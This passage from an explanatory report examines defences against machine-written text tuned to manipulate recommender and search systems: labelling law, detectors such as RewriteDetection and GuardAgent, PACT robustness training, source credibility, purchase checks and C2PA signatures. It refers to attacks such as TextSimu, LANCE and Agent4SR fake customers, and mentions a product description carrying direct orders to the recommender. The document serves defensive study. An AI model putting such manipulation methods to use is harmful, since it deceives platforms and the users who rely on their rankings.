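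The code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic says the code has about 190 signatories. According to the law firm Cobalt, nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August, though the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible. PPC Land adds that publishers must still label text that a model generated before that date if they publish it later.

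These rules cover who or what wrote a text, regardless of whether it is true. The public-interest duty is unlikely to apply to an ordinary product description, however misleading. A newspaper doesn't need to label machine-assisted articles that it reviews, and a propaganda site that already invents its journalists may ignore the law. The rules may still help regulators, because it could be easier to prove that a site published unlabelled machine text without review than that its stories were false.

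### Looking for signs of manipulation

A platform can look for signs that someone has tuned a text to its recommender. Wang and colleagues, who created the TextSimu attack, also built a defence against it called RewriteDetection. It works as follows:

1. It splits an item's description into two parts.
2. It gives the first part to a language model, which writes the rest several times.
3. It measures how many short word sequences in the real second part also occur in the model's versions.
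4. It checks how much the item's number of recommendations changes when the model's version replaces the real one.

The idea behind the third step is that a language model tends to continue the same opening in similar ways, so a close match suggests machine writing. The fourth step looks for text with an unusual effect on the recommender. The two results combine into one score:

score = overlap + β × shift in recommendations

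Here β sets the weight of the shift. Wang and colleagues flag an item if its score exceeds 0.1.

Because the score is a sum, a high overlap alone is enough to flag an honest seller who used a language model. The shift may matter much less, because the formula divides it by the number of recommendations for all items. In the test on beauty products, TextSimu put items on 7.4% of 13,952 users' lists. With 50 places on each list, one such item would hold about 0.15% of all places, so β would have to be nearly 70 for the shift alone to reach the threshold.

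RewriteDetection reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.96 on three collections of Amazon products. The two small language models that Wang and colleagues tried as detectors scored 0.64 to 0.70 without training and 0.85 to 0.88 after it. RewriteDetection's scores may overstate how well it works, because the Amazon data predate ChatGPT and the genuine descriptions were therefore probably written by humans. If so, the test shows that RewriteDetection can distinguish TextSimu's text from human text, but not whether it can distinguish that text from an honest seller's machine-written description.

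The F1 score also does not show how many genuine listings the detector would flag in practice. On beauty products, RewriteDetection had a precision of 0.948 and a recall of 0.925. If the test contained 1,000 manipulated listings and 1,000 genuine ones, the detector caught 925 of the manipulated listings. Since these made up 94.8% of everything it flagged, it also flagged about 51 genuine listings, a false-positive rate of about 5%.

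If only 1% of 10,000 listings are manipulated, the detector catches about 93 of those 100 but also flags about 500 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 16% of the flagged listings are manipulated. At five minutes each, a person would need about 50 hours to review all the flagged listings.

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns written rules. It starts with a few rules about common signs of manipulation and applies them to pairs of genuine and altered texts. A language model reviews the mistakes in batches of three and revises the rules. To judge a new text, GPT-5 uses the final rules and the three most similar earlier examples.

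The next table shows how several detectors would perform if 1% of listings were manipulated. The last four rows come from the tests by Yang and colleagues.

| Detector and listings | Manipulated listings caught | Genuine listings flagged | Manipulated share of flagged listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewriteDetection, beauty products | 92.5% | 5.1% | 16% |
| GuardAgent, musical instruments | 88% | 3% | 23% |
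| GuardAgent, Yelp businesses | 68% | 1% | 41% |
| Trained RoBERTa, musical instruments | 60% | 8% | 7% |
| Perplexity threshold, musical instruments | 2% | 1% | 2% |

GuardAgent's flags on Yelp are the most reliable, but it misses about a third of the manipulated listings. An estimated 41% of the listings it flags are actually manipulated. That figure is uncertain because the published false-positive rate is a round 1%. The share would be 58% if the true rate were 0.5%, and 31% if it were 1.5%. The perplexity threshold is almost useless because it flags only text that is unusually hard to predict, and manipulated text often isn't.

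These detectors were tested on different attacks, so the table doesn't show which is best. Yang and colleagues included crude changes, such as typing errors and stray punctuation, which GuardAgent was good at catching. It was weaker on word substitutions, which can read naturally. They also tested it on a type of attack missing from its training, and it caught every case. But in the published example, the product description contains rows of exclamation marks and direct orders to the recommender, so a much simpler program might have caught it too.

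Repairing suspicious text has a similar weakness. In the experiments on guided word substitution in Amazon titles, GPT-3.5 corrected likely mistakes before the recommender saw the titles. This removed at least 90% of the extra exposure from typing errors, but only 3% to 35% of that from word substitution.

Zhao and colleagues tried to detect the news rewrites produced by their attack, LANCE. They used GPT-2 to calculate how probable each word was, then trained a small neural network to tell original articles from rewrites. The network was right just over 70% of the time for rewrites aimed at the recommender NAML, and less often for those aimed at NRMS and LSTUR. Those two recommenders don't use abstracts, so the detector probably had less text to work with.

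An accuracy of 70% would be far too low for automatic removal. If the detector misclassified manipulated and unmanipulated articles at the same rate, and 1% of articles were manipulated, only about 2% of the articles it flagged would be manipulated. The detector also compared rewrites with originals, so it may have learned to recognise machine editing in general.

Checking text with a language model can also be expensive. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a defence for search and shopping systems that allows one model call for each candidate before ranking, so a search with ten candidates could need ten extra calls. A shop could make fewer calls by checking a listing only when its seller edits it. The defence also lets the platform demote a suspicious listing instead of removing it, so a false alarm does less damage to an honest seller.

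### Making wording count for less

A platform can avoid judging individual texts by training its recommender to give different wordings of the same item similar scores. Chen and colleagues do this for news headlines with a method called PACT. They first collect rewrites of each headline from 16 combinations of language models and rewriting methods, including versions of the LANCE and ATR attacks. They discard rewrites that change the facts. Each time a headline comes up in training, the program picks one of its rewrites at random and compares the two scores for the same user. Training then minimises roughly this total:

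total penalty = penalty for predicting clicks badly + 0.3 × ((score of rewrite − score of original) / τ)²

Here τ is a constant that puts score differences on a common scale. Because the formula squares the difference, a rewrite that changes the score by 0.6 adds four times the penalty of one that changes it by 0.3. The click penalty keeps the recommender from giving every article the same score.

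PACT was compared with two earlier methods: an adaptation of the style-resistant fake-news detector SheepDog and a correction for the preference for machine-written text. The table shows how often LANCE's rewrites raised an article's rank for a user.

| Recommender | No defence | SheepDog method | Source-bias correction | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 57.1% | 55.2% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| NRMS | 61.4% | 58.4% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
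| LSTUR | 56.6% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 53.3% |

PACT lowered the success rate by 3.3 to 6.0 percentage points. A rewrite with no systematic effect would still raise an article's rank about half the time, so the attack's advantage is the amount by which its success rate exceeds 50%. PACT removed between half and two-thirds of that advantage. The promoted articles also appeared in users' top 50 lists 20% to 29% less often than without a defence.

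The defence protected LSTUR much more than NRMS. LANCE's average gain fell from 959 places to 50 on LSTUR, but only from 2,275 to 1,271 on NRMS.

PACT did not depend on being trained on the exact attack. Chen and colleagues tested it on rewrites from Google's Gemma models, which they had kept out of its training. When they also removed the LANCE examples from the training data, the attack's success rate rose by only about half a percentage point. Retraining LANCE against the defended recommenders did not raise its success rate, although an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

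Chen and colleagues checked for lost relevance using four standard measures of how highly a recommender ranks the articles that users clicked. NRMS got worse on all four, by up to 1.26%. NAML improved slightly on one and got worse on the others, by up to 0.49%. LSTUR improved on all four, by up to 0.74%. PACT gave the recommenders some extra training, which might explain LSTUR's gain. The test lists included LANCE's rewrites, but these affected only 300 of 42,416 articles, so the results should be close to those for ordinary news.

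PACT adds no delay when users request recommendations, but the platform first has to generate a varied set of rewrites. When Chen and colleagues used one source of rewrites instead of 16, the defence was weaker on all three recommenders. Rewrites from trained attacks helped more than those from ordinary prompts, so the platform may have to build attacks on its own system.

Reducing the influence of wording can also hurt honest publishers and their readers, because a clearer headline may improve a story's ranking less and some readers may prefer a particular style. PACT gives different wordings of a false story more similar scores, but it doesn't penalise falsehood, so a false story on a popular subject can still rank well.

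Corrections to search programs have had similar drawbacks. Huang and colleagues found that correction made searches less accurate, and *Perplexity Trap* reports overcorrection.

A recommender could also favour credible sources, for example by calculating:

final score = relevance + w × credibility

Suppose a true story has a relevance of 0.80 and comes from an outlet with a credibility of 0.9, while a false one has a relevance of 0.86 and comes from an outlet with a credibility of 0.2. If the recommender multiplies credibility by a weight w of 0.1 and adds it to relevance, the true story ranks higher, with 0.89 against 0.88. But a new local paper that also starts at a credibility of 0.2 would need stories 0.07 points more relevant than the established outlet's to get the same score. The weight needed to rank the false story lower could therefore also keep readers from seeing honest new outlets.

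Chen and colleagues gave their recommenders only headlines, categories and reading histories, so their experiments can't show how much adding source credibility would help. The benefit would depend on how hard it is for attackers to exploit a trusted source's reputation. The Iranian operators placed articles by invented journalists in established outlets, and a credibility score based on the outlet would have favoured those articles.

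### Evidence outside the text

A shop can check whether a reviewer bought the product, and fluent writing can't fake a purchase. This check makes attacks that need many accounts more expensive. On a site with ten million real customers, Agent4SR would need 500,000 fake ones. If each had to buy a $10 product, the orders would cost $5 million.

The attacker would get much of that money back, however, because the fake customers would be buying the attacker's own product. If the shop kept a 15% commission, the purchases would cost the attacker $750,000 plus delivery. The attacker would pay full price for other sellers' products, so a fake customer with a varied purchase history would cost more than one who bought only the attacker's product.

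A verified purchase shows that someone placed an order, but their review may still be dishonest because brokers can refund real buyers. Requiring a purchase would also exclude honest reviews from people who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere.

Purchase records and browsing histories can help a platform decide which text to examine. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first uses cheap checks of behaviour to find suspicious users, then has a language model check item titles and descriptions for consistency. This saves money because the model examines only what the first stage flags. But Agent4SR gives its fake customers consistent tastes, so the first stage might miss some of them.

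For news, the equivalent evidence is who published the story. A publisher can use a secret key to attach a digital signature to a file. Anyone can then check that the publisher signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A forger can copy a newspaper's layout and style but can't produce its signature without the key.

The main standard for signed records of a file's origin is C2PA, which stores the record in the file's metadata. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but that adoption across the industry was uneven. Because many honest publishers don't sign their files, a platform can't treat a missing signature as evidence of deceit.

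Signatures are also easy to lose. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to supported files that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images, but warns that taking a screenshot or changing the format can remove them. If someone copies the text of a signed article into a social media post, the post does not include the file's signature.

Even an intact signature shows only where a file came from and doesn't prove that its contents are true. Russian operators reported tricking Peruvian schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, which gave the press real events to cover. A signed photograph of one of these events would have been genuine but would not have revealed who was behind it.
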